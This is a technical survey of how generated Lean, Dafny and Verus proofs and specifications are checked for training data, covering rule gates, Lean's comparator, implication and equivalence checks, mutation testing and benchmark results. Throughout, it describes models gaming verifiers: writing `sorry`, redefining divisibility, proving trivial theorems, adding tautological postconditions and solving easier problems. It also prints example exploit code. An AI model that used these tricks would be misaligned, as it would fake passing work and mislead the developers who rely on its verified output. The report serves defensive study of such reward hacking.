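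Vempaty and colleagues caution that the gate also rejects meaningful postconditions written directly in the program. It would reject the correct `Max` program at the start of this report because its postconditions, though they describe the maximum completely, don't name a predicate from a separate file.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce:

```
// Specification file
predicate Acceptable(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { true }

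// Program file
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures Acceptable(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

This program always returns 0. It verifies because `Acceptable` is true of any output, and it passes the gate because the postcondition names a predicate from the specification.

Results from VCG, the authors' own system, show that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples. VCG uses separate model-driven agents to write the specification, the program and the proof, and it runs the gate inside the loop that repairs failed proofs. Across five benchmarks it produced 18,008 verified components, all of which pass the gate. The Rust programs that failed hidden tests (11.48% on MBPP-Rust and 14.82% on VeriContest) came from this system, so they had all passed both the gate and Dafny.

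Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good specification either. On VeriContest, 1,316 of VCG's verified samples passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then put them through a stricter evaluation that also examines the preconditions and runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every part. A developer who tested only the programs would have kept the other 781 as examples of verified code.

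Selecting for postconditions may also lower the quality of the programs. In the reproduced pipeline, HumanEval samples with a postcondition passed tests 14 percentage points less often than samples without one, and the gaps on the other two benchmarks were 6.5 and 9.4 points. The HumanEval comparison has only 86 samples with a postcondition, and the model may have written postconditions more often for harder problems. Still, a developer who keeps only samples with postconditions should also test the programs.

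### Which failures rules settle

The three depths of rule catch different tricks, so a developer who works in Lean needs more than one of them:

| What the candidate does | Search for `sorry` | Syntax tree compared with the problem | Approved list of axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes `sorry` in the proof | Rejects | Rejects, if the rule bans it | Rejects |
| Leaves a gap through `apply?` | Accepts | Accepts, unless the rule bans `apply?` | Rejects |
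| Proves a trivial theorem under the same name | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Redefines divisibility | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Correctly proves a badly stated problem | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A list of banned constructs can cover only tricks that somebody has noticed. The LongCat team found their nine patterns by reading the work of a model that had already learned to cheat. In AlphaVerus, the model moved on to other tricks after the ban on `assume(false)`. Each time, someone has to notice the new trick, work out how it passes and write another rule.

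A list of approved axioms needs less upkeep than a list of banned ones. A rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms rejects any theorem whose axiom listing contains another, including a new one that a model invents. Lean's comparator tool uses a list of this kind. The approach works because Lean tracks every axiom a theorem uses, so the developer doesn't have to predict how a model might introduce one.

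But a list of approved axioms can also reject correct proofs. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result, which adds the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` to the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to ban or restrict the tactic because bugs in Lean's compiler have allowed proofs of false statements. The LongCat team print, as a good example, a proof outline that uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. An approved list of three axioms would reject any finished proof that kept this step, even though the claim is true. The loss is small here because Lean should be able to prove the same fact without the tactic.

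Restricting changes to the surrounding code has a bigger drawback. A developer could block every redefinition by allowing the model to write only the body of the target proof, but that would also rule out separate helper lemmas, which the LongCat model uses to break hard theorems into parts. With this method and a budget of 32 attempts, it solved 28.9% of PutnamBench, compared with 10.4% when it wrote whole proofs with the same kind of compiler feedback. The strict rule could therefore exclude many of the proofs most worth learning from. The developer could instead permit new lemmas, but someone would have to maintain a list of the definitions and commands that can change the problem.

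Rules can give some warning of a badly stated problem. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Someone who overlooks this can write a statement that means something they never intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that find such subtractions and divisions and then try to prove that the problem's conditions make them harmless. If the proof attempt fails, the checker raises a warning.

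The checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of five benchmarks, which overlap heavily. Only 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that the statement had a serious defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions. The rest needed judgement. On ProverBench, a language model reviewed the context and cut 427 findings to 277, without losing any that the authors had confirmed as real.

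Rules can therefore determine whether a candidate contains a banned construct, depends on an unapproved axiom or alters the code around a fixed problem, but not whether a specification fits its task. The postcondition `ensures result >= 0` was useless for `Max` but would be good for a function that counts items.

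## Comparing a candidate with a reference statement or specification

A developer who has a trusted statement of the task can compare each candidate with it, but the form of that reference limits how much the comparison can prove. If the reference is a Lean theorem, a tool can verify that the candidate proves exactly that theorem. If it is a specification in the candidate's language, a solver can try to prove that the candidate guarantees at least as much as the reference. If it is plain English or a program in another language, a person or a model has to judge whether the two mean the same thing, and training runs usually use a model because of their scale. Software patches seldom have a formal specification, so developers compare them by running the code.

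### Proving exactly the same theorem

Lean's comparator tool makes the strictest comparison. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in the registry of Lean packages, explains how it works. The developer writes the theorem in a challenge file, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. The submission must contain a theorem with the same name and a real proof. Comparator then takes six steps:

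1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the code can write to disk.
2. It exports the compiled challenge as fully expanded definitions and theorems.
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way.
4. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every definition the statement uses is also the same.
5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the developer's list.
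6. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel, which checks every proof again. The developer can add a second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in Rust.

Step 4 catches the trick in which a model left the theorem's text unchanged but redefined divisibility above it. The "divides" symbol in the submission expands to the model's own definition, so the submitted statement differs from the reference statement.

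Comparator uses a sandbox because Lean code can run commands while it compiles. If someone had already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, it could have replaced the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one. Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has done so. It also assumes that the sandbox works, that at least one of the kernels in use is correct, and that the developer can trust the challenge and everything it imports. Under those conditions, a submission that passes proves the challenge's statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel.

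For training data, the weakest of these assumptions is usually that the challenge is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls comparator the "gold standard" but lists a mistaken or misleading challenge among the remaining risks. Some of the benchmark statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified as defective had contradictory conditions. Comparator would accept a proof that used the contradiction, because the proof is valid for the statement in the file.

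The guarantee is also weaker when the submission has to supply part of the statement. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so the challenge leaves a definition open. In an example from Reservoir, the solver must define a proposition and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a submission can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator accepts this, so the instructions require a person or another program to check the submission further whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

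SafeVerify, an older tool, does a similar job with fewer protections. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays the compiled versions of the target and submission files through the kernel and checks that every theorem and definition in the target has a counterpart of the same name, kind and type in the submission. It permits only the three standard axioms. It doesn't build the submission in a sandbox or replay imported files, so the developer has to handle both separately. It also lets a submission change the body of any definition that depends on a `sorry`, so if a finished function g calls an unfinished function f, the submission may rewrite g as well.

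### Correct proofs that fail the identity check

In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a user reported how many proofs by coding agents SafeVerify accepted on several Lean benchmarks (Patel, December 2025). Among proofs that compiled without `sorry`, SafeVerify accepted 203 of 234 (87%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and 90 of 92 by a GPT-5.1 model.

Most of the rejected proofs used `native_decide`, the tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result. Some uses were harmless, such as a step showing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another proof, the model solved an entire Putnam problem by having the computer count every case. The tool rejects both proofs for the same reason, but for a developer who wants to teach mathematical reasoning, losing the first matters much more than losing the second. Patel notes that telling the models in the prompt to avoid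 the tactic would have prevented most of these failures.

Other rejections have nothing to do with the proof. In the same discussion, the Lean user Eric Wieser pointed out that identical text in two files can expand to different terms, because Lean generates names for auxiliary definitions and may already have used some of them in one file. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), a discussion Rute started, a developer of the theorem prover Seed-Prover described a similar problem with that team's own check. Adding the standard line `open Classical` above a theorem sometimes made it fail the check, because the line can change which procedure Lean uses to decide yes-or-no questions in the statement, such as whether two elements are equal. The team inspected these few cases by hand and found no hacks. Neither discussion gives a rate for this kind of error.

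Comparator can also fail to run. One user in Rute's discussion got an error until he switched to a different Lean version. An automated pipeline should record such crashes separately, or it will discard good proofs as cheating.

### Promising at least as much as the reference

Identity is too strict for generated specifications, because two people can describe the same behaviour in different words. Logical implication allows for this. Let P_ref and Q_ref be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P and Q the candidate's. The candidate's specification is at least as strong as the reference if

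- P_ref ⇒ P (the precondition check)
- P_ref ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q_ref) (the postcondition check)

The precondition check ensures that the candidate accepts every input the reference accepts. The postcondition check ensures that, on those inputs, the candidate permits only outputs the reference permits. A stronger specification therefore has a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition.

In this example, the reference is the correct specification of `Max`. A candidate with the postcondition `result >= 0` fails the postcondition check because it permits 0 on [5, 3, 7]. A candidate that requires at least two elements fails the precondition check because it excludes the list [5]. A candidate that extends the reference to the empty list, by returning 0, passes both checks.

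The two checks can't replace the verifier. A candidate with `ensures false` passes the postcondition check, since `false` implies every postcondition. The verifier rejects it, because no program that finishes can meet that postcondition.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) used these checks as a reward. Its models receive a Dafny program without annotations and must write its specification. At first, the reward depended only on whether the result had valid syntax and verified. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add ones that were always true, such as `ensures 500 <= 5000`. Yan and colleagues then added a "subset reward" for specifications at least as strong as the reference. To calculate it, they insert the two implications into the program as extra clauses and check whether Dafny can prove them.

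The table shows results on 512 programs that the models had not seen in training.

| Model size | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3 billion | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | Fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
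| 14 billion | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward, the smaller model's verified share rose by 37 percentage points, but its share of strong specifications rose by only 4. Adding the subset reward lowered the verified share by 10 points and raised the share of strong specifications by 14. The last column measures what the subset reward trains for, so some improvement is unsurprising. But each success in that column depends on a proof, which is much harder to exploit than a model's assessment.

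Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model after this training. They classed 60 (52.2%) as weak specifications, 51 (44.3%) as specifications that Dafny could not verify and 4 (3.5%) as trivial. Three of the trivial ones were `ensures true`, and the fourth stated that something equals itself. A rule against obvious tautologies would therefore have caught very few of these failures. The proportions might differ in a model trained on the verification reward alone.

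The figure of 60 probably overstates how many specifications were weak. It also includes cases where Dafny could not parse the inserted clauses or reported an error about a function's `reads` clause, which declares what memory the function may read. Neither problem shows that the specification was weak, so some of the 60 may be false rejections, but the analysis doesn't count these separately.

### When the reference is the weaker side

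The reference itself can be wrong. In Re:Form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, Dafny verified them, and people only spot-checked the results. One failure that the paper classes as weak comes from a program that handles weather readings. The reference requires every reading to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes no sense as a limit on humidity or air pressure. The model's version requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0. It fails the precondition check because the reference allows a humidity of −5 and the model's version doesn't. The rejection is correct under the definition, but the model's limits on those two readings are more sensible.

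One specification that the paper counts as a success appears to have a mistake. The task is to find a princess, marked `p`, on a square grid. The reference assumes that there is one and requires her position. The model's specification also covers grids without a princess, where the answer is (−1, −1), and Yan and colleagues describe it as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, it has one clause for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is. The answer (−1, 3) isn't a position on the grid, but it satisfies both clauses because neither applies to it. The printed version should therefore fail the postcondition check. The mistake is easy to miss by eye, which is a good reason to have a solver do the comparison.

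If Dafny proves both implications, they hold, but if it fails to prove one, the candidate may be weaker than the reference or the proof may be too hard to find automatically. An implication check therefore discards some good specifications, and probably more on harder tasks, where the proofs are longer.

### Comparing code with its own specification

Trusted references are expensive. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, try to do without them by checking whether a candidate's code and specification match each other exactly. Dafny already proves one direction, that the code meets the specification. The other direction asks whether the specification describes the code completely, and Zeng and colleagues test it with a short script. Suppose `Max` returns the larger of two integers, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least a. The script amounts to this:

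```
method CheckSpec(a: int, b: int)
{
  var guess: int := *;
  assume guess >= a;
  var answer := Max(a, b);
  assert answer == guess;
}
```

The asterisk stands for any integer, and the `assume` line restricts it to integers that satisfy the postcondition. This `assume` is legitimate because the script only tests the specification and never becomes training data. The last line asserts that the integer equals the program's answer. For the inputs 3 and 5, the program returns 5, but 4 also satisfies the postcondition, so Dafny can't prove the assertion and the candidate gets no credit.

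When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies on the called method's specification and ignores its body. The script therefore tests whether the specification permits only one output for each input:

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

If it does, and the code verifies, that one output must be the code's own.

This check catches underspecified programs without any reference, including ones that experts wrote. An earlier review found faulty specifications in 10% of 50 hand-written Dafny programs. Zeng and colleagues found nine more programs with ambiguous specifications or errors in the code. A developer who uses a benchmark's specifications as references could run this check on them first.

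The check can't detect when the code and specification agree on the wrong task. The faulty AlphaVerus translation of R would pass, since its code and postcondition agree. In a similar case from Zeng and colleagues, the task was to count the distinct ways to arrange players in a chess tournament bracket. The generated code returned 2^(n−1) for n players, and its postcondition required the same number. That formula counts the possible sequences of wins and losses in a fixed bracket. For four players it gives 8, while the number of different brackets is 3, or 24 if swapping the two sides of a match counts as a new arrangement. The code also passed 85% of the model-written tests for the problem.

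Models can exploit this gap by solving an easier problem and specifying it precisely. On new problems that Zeng and colleagues generated for the benchmark, GPT-5 did best, producing matching code and specifications for 2.65% of problems with four attempts each. On inspection, many of those matches were simplified programs that did not do what the user had asked. The models tested were from 2025, and stronger ones may produce many more matching pairs, both faithful and simplified.

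The formula also covers only inputs that the precondition permits, so a candidate with `requires false` would pass.

The check also rejects correct specifications for tasks with several right answers. Suppose a search function may return any position where a value occurs. If it searches the list [4, 4] for 4, both 0 and 1 are right, so a faithful specification permits both and gets no credit. A developer who used the score as a filter would remove all such tasks from the training data.

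### Asking a model whether two descriptions agree

No solver can compare a formal statement with an English one, so a model usually makes this comparison. It is commonly used in autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. In the pipeline for *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a model writes several Lean versions of each problem. Lean checks that each version compiles with `sorry` as its proof, and a second model discards versions whose meaning differs from the original. If none remains, the first model uses the feedback from both checks to revise its best attempt until a version passes.

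Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad translation will get past the second model, just as heavy sampling made tricks more likely in AlphaVerus. The proving stage can then raise the share of bad statements further, because mistranslated problems are often easier to prove.

Zeng and colleagues use models for the comparison that their equivalence score can't make. Grok 4 receives only the formal specification, works out the least code that would satisfy it, and describes in English the problem that code solves. Claude 4 then compares this description with the original task and gives a score from 0 to 100. Describing the least code makes omissions from the specification easier to spot. One task was to check whether a visitor's route through a museum used only connected rooms and passed certain checkpoints in order. When Zeng and colleagues deleted the connected-rooms requirement from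 the specification, Grok wrote that the program ignored connections, and Claude gave the description a score of 30.

Claude scored the chess bracket program 5 out of 100, which is fair, but the printed explanation is about revenues at a ski resort. In another museum case, the explanation printed with a score of 0 is about mountain elevations. Either the paper's examples are mixed up or the judge compared the wrong texts, so neither score is good evidence that the judge works.

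The judge's prompt could also cause errors, because it includes a check that the two descriptions have the same requirements for running time and memory. A Dafny specification normally doesn't include either, so a correct one could lose points.

A developer needs to know how often the judge agrees with people. Zeng and colleagues report that Grok's translations succeeded for 82.98% of a filtered set of specifications, but Claude 4 Sonnet decided what counted as success, so the figure measures how often one model approved of another's work. The remaining 17% could be due to faulty specifications, poor translations or errors by the judge, and only human labels could tell these causes apart. Zeng and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier system, Clover, because its model-based comparisons had high error rates.

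### One translation under each check

A Fibonacci function shows how far the checks can disagree. Suppose the Dafny reference computes the nth Fibonacci number for any natural number n:

```
method ComputeFib(n: nat) returns (result: nat)
  ensures result == Fib(n)
```

Two Verus translations keep the postcondition but return an unsigned 32-bit integer, so each needs a limit on n. One uses n ≤ 47 and the other uses n ≤ 5. Both limits come from the AlphaVerus comparison prompt, which treats the first as reasonable and the second as wrong.

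An identity check rejects both. The check can't compare Dafny with Verus directly, but if the developer restates the specifications as Lean theorems, each limit adds a condition that the challenge doesn't have.

The implication check rejects both as well. The reference accepts every natural number, so n = 48 is a counterexample for one translation and n = 6 for the other. A developer can repair this by adding the machine's limit to the reference as a precondition:

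Fib(n) ≤ 4,294,967,295

The 48th Fibonacci number is 4,807,526,976 and the sequence never decreases, so every n that meets this condition is at most 47. The translation with n ≤ 47 now passes. The translation with n ≤ 5 still fails, because the sixth Fibonacci number is 8 and so n = 6 also meets the condition. The solver may need a separate lemma stating that the sequence never decreases. Someone also has to write a suitable condition for each task.

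The equivalence score accepts both translations if their code verifies, because each specification fixes a single output for every input it permits.

A model judge that follows the AlphaVerus prompt can make the distinction without any of this preparation.

| Check | n ≤ 47 | n ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical statement | Rejects | Rejects |
| Implication, original reference | Rejects | Rejects |
| Implication, reference with the 32-bit limit | Accepts | Rejects |
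| Equivalence of code and specification | Accepts | Accepts |
| Model judge that follows the AlphaVerus prompt | Accepts | Rejects |

The judge's correct verdicts are weak evidence of how it would handle other functions, since the prompt contains the answers. A factorial function would be a harder test. The factorial of 12 is 479,001,600, and the factorial of 13 is too large for 32 bits, so n ≤ 12 is the loosest possible limit. A judge that has learned to treat small limits as suspicious could easily reject it, whereas the implication check with the 32-bit condition would accept it once the solver found the proof.

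## Searching for wrong programs and outputs that a specification accepts

Many generated tasks have no trusted reference to compare against. A developer can still show that a specification is weak by finding a wrong program that it accepts, or a wrong output that it accepts for one input. Similarly, for theorems, the developer can search for contradictory hypotheses or a counterexample.

### What counts as an exploit

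Let P(x) be the precondition, Q(x, y) the postcondition, and Right(x) the set of outputs that the task's author would accept for the input x. A program z that finishes on every permitted input is an exploit if

- P(x) ⇒ Q(x, z(x)) for every input x
- P(x) holds and z(x) ∉ Right(x) for at least one input x

The verifier can prove that a program meets the specification, but showing that the program is wrong requires a test, a reference program or a person. AlphaVerus's exploit model instead relies on the assumption that a trivial program is never right.

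A single exploit proves that the specification is weak, but a failed search does not prove that it is precise. The search may never have tried an exploit, or the verifier may have been unable to prove a program that does meet the specification.

The definition covers only the inputs the precondition permits. If a sorting task has `requires |a| <= 1`, a program that returns its input unchanged is correct on every permitted input. No exploit exists under this definition, although the specification is useless.

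### Four specifications for sorting

Suppose the task is to sort a list of integers, and the specification requires only that the result is in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The program returns an empty list. It verifies because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. To block this exploit, the author can require the result to be as long as the input:

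```
  ensures |r| == |a|
{
  r := seq(|a|, i => 0);
}
```

The new program returns a list of zeros of the right length, which is also in order. The author can then require the input and the result to contain the same values:

```
  ensures forall v :: v in a <==> v in r
```

The specification now rejects zeros, but it is still weak. For the input [1, 1, 2], it accepts [1, 2, 2], which is in order, has three elements and contains only the values 1 and 2.

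A search for trivial programs is very unlikely to find this last gap. If a list has n values and no repeats, the specification permits only the correct output, because all n values must fit into n places in increasing order. Any program that meets the specification must therefore sort every such list correctly. An exploit could sort the list, remove the repeats and fill the remaining places with the largest value, which turns [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and then [1, 2, 2]. But this exploit contains a complete sorting algorithm, and its author would have to prove in Dafny that it meets the specification.

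Altering a correct output takes much less work than searching for a wrong program. For example, the correct output for [1, 1, 2] is also [1, 1, 2], and raising or lowering one element by 1 gives six wrong outputs. The developer can evaluate the postconditions on each of them without writing a program or a proof.

| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it | Altered outputs accepted |
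|---|---|---|
| In order | Returns an empty list | 4 of 6 |
| In order, same length | Returns zeros | 4 of 6 |
| In order, same length, same values | Sorts, removes repeats and pads | 1 of 6 |
| In order, same count of each value | None | 0 of 6 |

The correct specification, in the last row, uses `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, which compares how often each value occurs.

An accepted wrong output is enough to show that an exploit exists. Let m be a correct program, and let y′ be a wrong output that the specification accepts for the input x₀. Then this program is an exploit:

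z(x) = y′ if x = x₀, and m(x) otherwise

With the input [1, 2, 3], however, the specification in the third row rejects every wrong output because the list has no repeats. The developer needs an input with a repeated value and at least one other value to find a wrong output that the specification accepts.

### Short programs that are right

A filter that rejects a specification whenever a short program verifies against it would discard exact specifications for many easy tasks. For example, if the task is to return the first element of a list, the specification `ensures r == a[0]` is exact, and the correct program is the single line `r := a[0]`.

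The filter can avoid this by running the short program and the candidate on the same inputs and rejecting the specification only if their outputs differ. For the first-element task, the two programs always agree. For `Max` with the weak postcondition `result >= 0`, a correct candidate returns 7 on [5, 3, 7] and the short program returns 0, so the filter rejects the specification.

This repair has two weaknesses. If the candidate is a degenerate solution that always returns 0, a short program that returns 0 gives the same output on every input. The filter would have to try another constant, such as 1, to find a difference. A difference also proves only that the specification permits more than one output. The two outputs may both be right, because some tasks have several right answers.

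### Changing the implementation

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, built a tool around this kind of comparison. They classify a specification by how many outputs it permits:

| Label | Outputs permitted |
|---|---|
| Strong | Exactly one for every permitted input |
| Weak | More than one for some permitted input |
| Infeasible | None for some permitted input |
| Vacuous | The precondition permits no input at all |

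The tool receives a verified Dafny method and works as follows:

1. It tries to prove that the specification is strong, using a version of Zeng and colleagues' equivalence check that calls the method twice and compares the results.
2. If the proof fails, the tool generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition and runs the original method on them.
3. It makes small changes to the implementation, such as swapping two list elements or adding 1 to an expression. Dafny checks each changed program, or mutant, against the original specification.
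4. It runs every mutant that verifies on the same inputs. If a mutant's output differs from the original's, the tool saves the mutant and the input as a certificate of weakness.

Anyone can check a certificate without trusting the program or model that produced it. The check consists of running Dafny and a small validator, which also rejects any use of `assume`.

One certificate concerns a method that should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only a non-negative result, so when the tool replaced the body with `result := 0`, the mutant verified. With one existing rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

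Silva and colleagues ran the tool on 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis. They eventually certified 3,323 specifications as weak and 587 as strong. Mutation found 3,055 (91.9%) of the weak ones automatically. VeriEquivBench deliberately includes specifications that its makers labelled weak, so such a high share of weak specifications shouldn't be expected elsewhere. In Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of 218 specifications were weak.

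The experiment also tested a mutation that replaces the whole body of a program with default values, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this mutation alone exposed 68.7% of them while using 0.6% of the mutants. A set of 12 mutation types exposed 93.7%. A search for the simplest wrong program can therefore miss almost a third of weak specifications, though a model that writes many different short programs might do better than default values. Weak specifications also far outnumbered trivial ones among the Re:Form failures.

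People and models both miss weak specifications when they read them. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. In Dafny-Synthesis, 19 specifications that human annotators had labelled strong were also weak.

Weak specifications occur in real systems too. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. In that study, the system still verified after the code that removes duplicate requests was disabled. IronSpec, a framework from 2024, later found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect implementation verify. IronSpec changes the specification rather than the implementation. If the original program still meets a stricter version, the specification may have left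 something out.

### What mutation gets wrong

A mutant that passes verification doesn't always reveal a weakness in the specification. If a loop counts up from 0 to n, changing its condition from `i < n` to `i != n` doesn't change the result. Because of such equivalent mutants, the tool has to run the programs as well as verify them.

For 324 of the methods that the tool could not certify, Silva and colleagues instead used the mutation score, the fraction of mutants that failed to verify, and treated any score below 100% as a sign of a weak specification. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants, so a developer who filtered training data by this rule would have discarded them.

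A perfect score doesn't guarantee a strong specification either, since 21 weak specifications in the group reached 100%. This may be partly because a mutant usually keeps the original loop invariants, which can require more than the postcondition does. The mutant may then fail because it breaks an invariant, even if the specification would permit its output. Replacing the whole body also removes the invariants, which may partly explain why that mutation finds so many weaknesses.

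The tool missed 268 weak specifications in all:

| What went wrong | Methods |
|---|---|
| Input generation failed | 9 |
| No mutants | 7 |
| No permitted inputs found | 107 |
| Fewer than 50 inputs, no difference in output | 49 |
| At least 50 inputs, no difference in output | 96 |

Finding inputs is hard because random values rarely satisfy a strict precondition. For example, a random list of numbers is almost never in increasing order. The tool recognises common preconditions and directly builds inputs that satisfy them. Without this feature, it would have found no permitted input for another 346 methods.

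Silva and colleagues wrote certificates by hand for four of the 340 methods that were still uncertified and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could write either a wrong program with an input or a proof of strength, and it could retry using the validator's feedback. The validator accepted a certificate for every method, at an average cost of $0.27. This suggests that a capable exploit model can find weaknesses that fixed mutations miss. But these methods come from benchmarks and are fairly small, so larger programs may be harder.

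The experiment also tested Zeng and colleagues' original check. It proved 453 of the 587 strong specifications and failed on 134 (23%), while DafnyCert's version proved 515. Many of the remaining proofs needed an extra lemma that Dafny couldn't find alone, and more computing time would probably not have helped.

DafnyCert's labels have the same limits as the original check, since a strong specification may describe the wrong task and a weak one may suit a task with several right answers. For example, one Dafny-Synthesis method has a strong specification that doesn't match the method's English description.

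The search took 58 hours of computing time, or about 53 seconds per method. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a faster check, which took 4.2 hours on the same methods. The tool identifies which lines of a program the verifier used in its proof. If the proof doesn't need a line, the specification may not constrain what that line does. The tool also finds contradictory preconditions, because the proof then uses the contradiction and none of the program's lines.

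However, a proof can use every line of a program whose specification is weak. If the program computes `r := n * n + 1` and the postcondition is `r > 0`, the proof needs the program's only line, but the specification permits any positive number. ProofPulse classified 393 of the 3,323 weak specifications as strong and returned no result for another 57. It also classified 167 of the 587 strong ones as weak. It could help a developer decide which specifications to examine first, but using it as a filter would discard too much good data.

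### Altering outputs

Mutants have to verify before they count as evidence, and this can be impossible when the specification and the program are in different languages. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, had this problem when they built Lean4Commit0, a benchmark based on 108 software libraries. The libraries use Python, Rust, C, C++ or Java, but the specifications are in Lean. Li and colleagues therefore test the specifications on inputs and outputs:

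1. They run the original library on its test inputs. Every input and output must satisfy the Lean specification.
2. They alter the library's code so that its behaviour changes, and run the same inputs again. The new outputs should violate the specification.
3. A language model looks for trivial or irrelevant specifications and gives each one a score from 1 to 5.

A specification is too strict if it rejects the original outputs and too weak if it accepts the altered ones. One specification for Fabric, a library for running commands on remote computers, requires that a stored setting can be read back. If altered code returns the wrong setting, the result should violate that specification.

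The specifications rejected 98.6% of the altered behaviours on average. This figure comes after repeated revision against the same checks, so it doesn't measure how good the first drafts were. An average over altered behaviours also doesn't measure how many specifications accept at least one wrong output. For example, the sorting specification that permitted [1, 2, 2] was weak even though it rejected five of the six altered outputs, or 83%.

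The threshold leaves room for such cases. Li and colleagues require every original output to pass, then compute a quality score:

quality = 0.5 × mutation rejection + 0.5 × model review

They admit a task if its score is at least 80%. A specification with a perfect review could therefore pass while accepting 40% of the altered behaviours. A developer who wants to keep exploits out of training data should inspect each accepted alteration separately. Some will be harmless, such as a different but equally valid ordering.

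VeriContest's Post2Exe also runs postconditions on correct and altered outputs. Vempaty and colleagues included a similar test in the stricter evaluation of their VeriContest samples.

### Conditions that are too weak or too strong

A specification can go wrong in four ways, because its precondition and postcondition can each be too weak or too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests for all four separately and illustrates them with a search task. Given a sorted array and a value k, the program should return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

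| Fault | Example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Requires every element to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Precondition too weak | Doesn't require a sorted array | It accepts [3, 2, 3] |
| Postcondition too strong | Doesn't permit −1 | It rejects −1 when k is 24 and absent |
| Postcondition too weak | Permits any position of k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, but the leftmost is 1 |

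A search for exploits can find the weak postcondition but not the strict precondition. The precondition excludes arrays with repeated values, so a program can fail on all of them and still satisfy the specification. These failures don't count as exploits because the definition doesn't cover those inputs.

The other two faults mostly make verification harder. If the specification doesn't permit −1, no output is acceptable when k is absent, so no program can pass verification. If the precondition doesn't require a sorted array, binary search can't pass, though a program that checks every element still can. A developer who filters verified programs should worry most about preconditions that are too strong and postconditions that are too weak, because both make a task easier than it should be.

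Agarwal and colleagues take their tests from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The official tests provide valid inputs with correct outputs. Invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break each other's programs after those programs have passed the official tests. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid and makes a program fail, the postcondition should reject that program's output. These wrong outputs come from programs that were nearly right, so they may reveal subtler gaps than mechanical changes do.

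The resulting benchmark has 581 tasks, with an average of 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs per task. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that a specification accepts or rejects each case. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator compiles the specification into Rust code and runs it.

The table shows the share of tasks for which each model wrote a specification that passed every test. For the middle column, the tests include only valid inputs and correct outputs.

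| Model | Valid and correct cases only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

On nearly a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should but also accepted something wrong. A test suite with only correct examples would have missed all of these faulty specifications. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may write better specifications.

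The faults don't simply reflect a failure to understand the problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved, in Python, 153 (82%) of 187 tasks for which it had written a faulty specification. Each task had a single correct output per input. A model's correct program is therefore weak evidence that its specification for the same task is correct.

Asking GPT-5.3-Codex to check its own work helped only partly. It approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written, whereas running the specifications produced a counterexample for each one.

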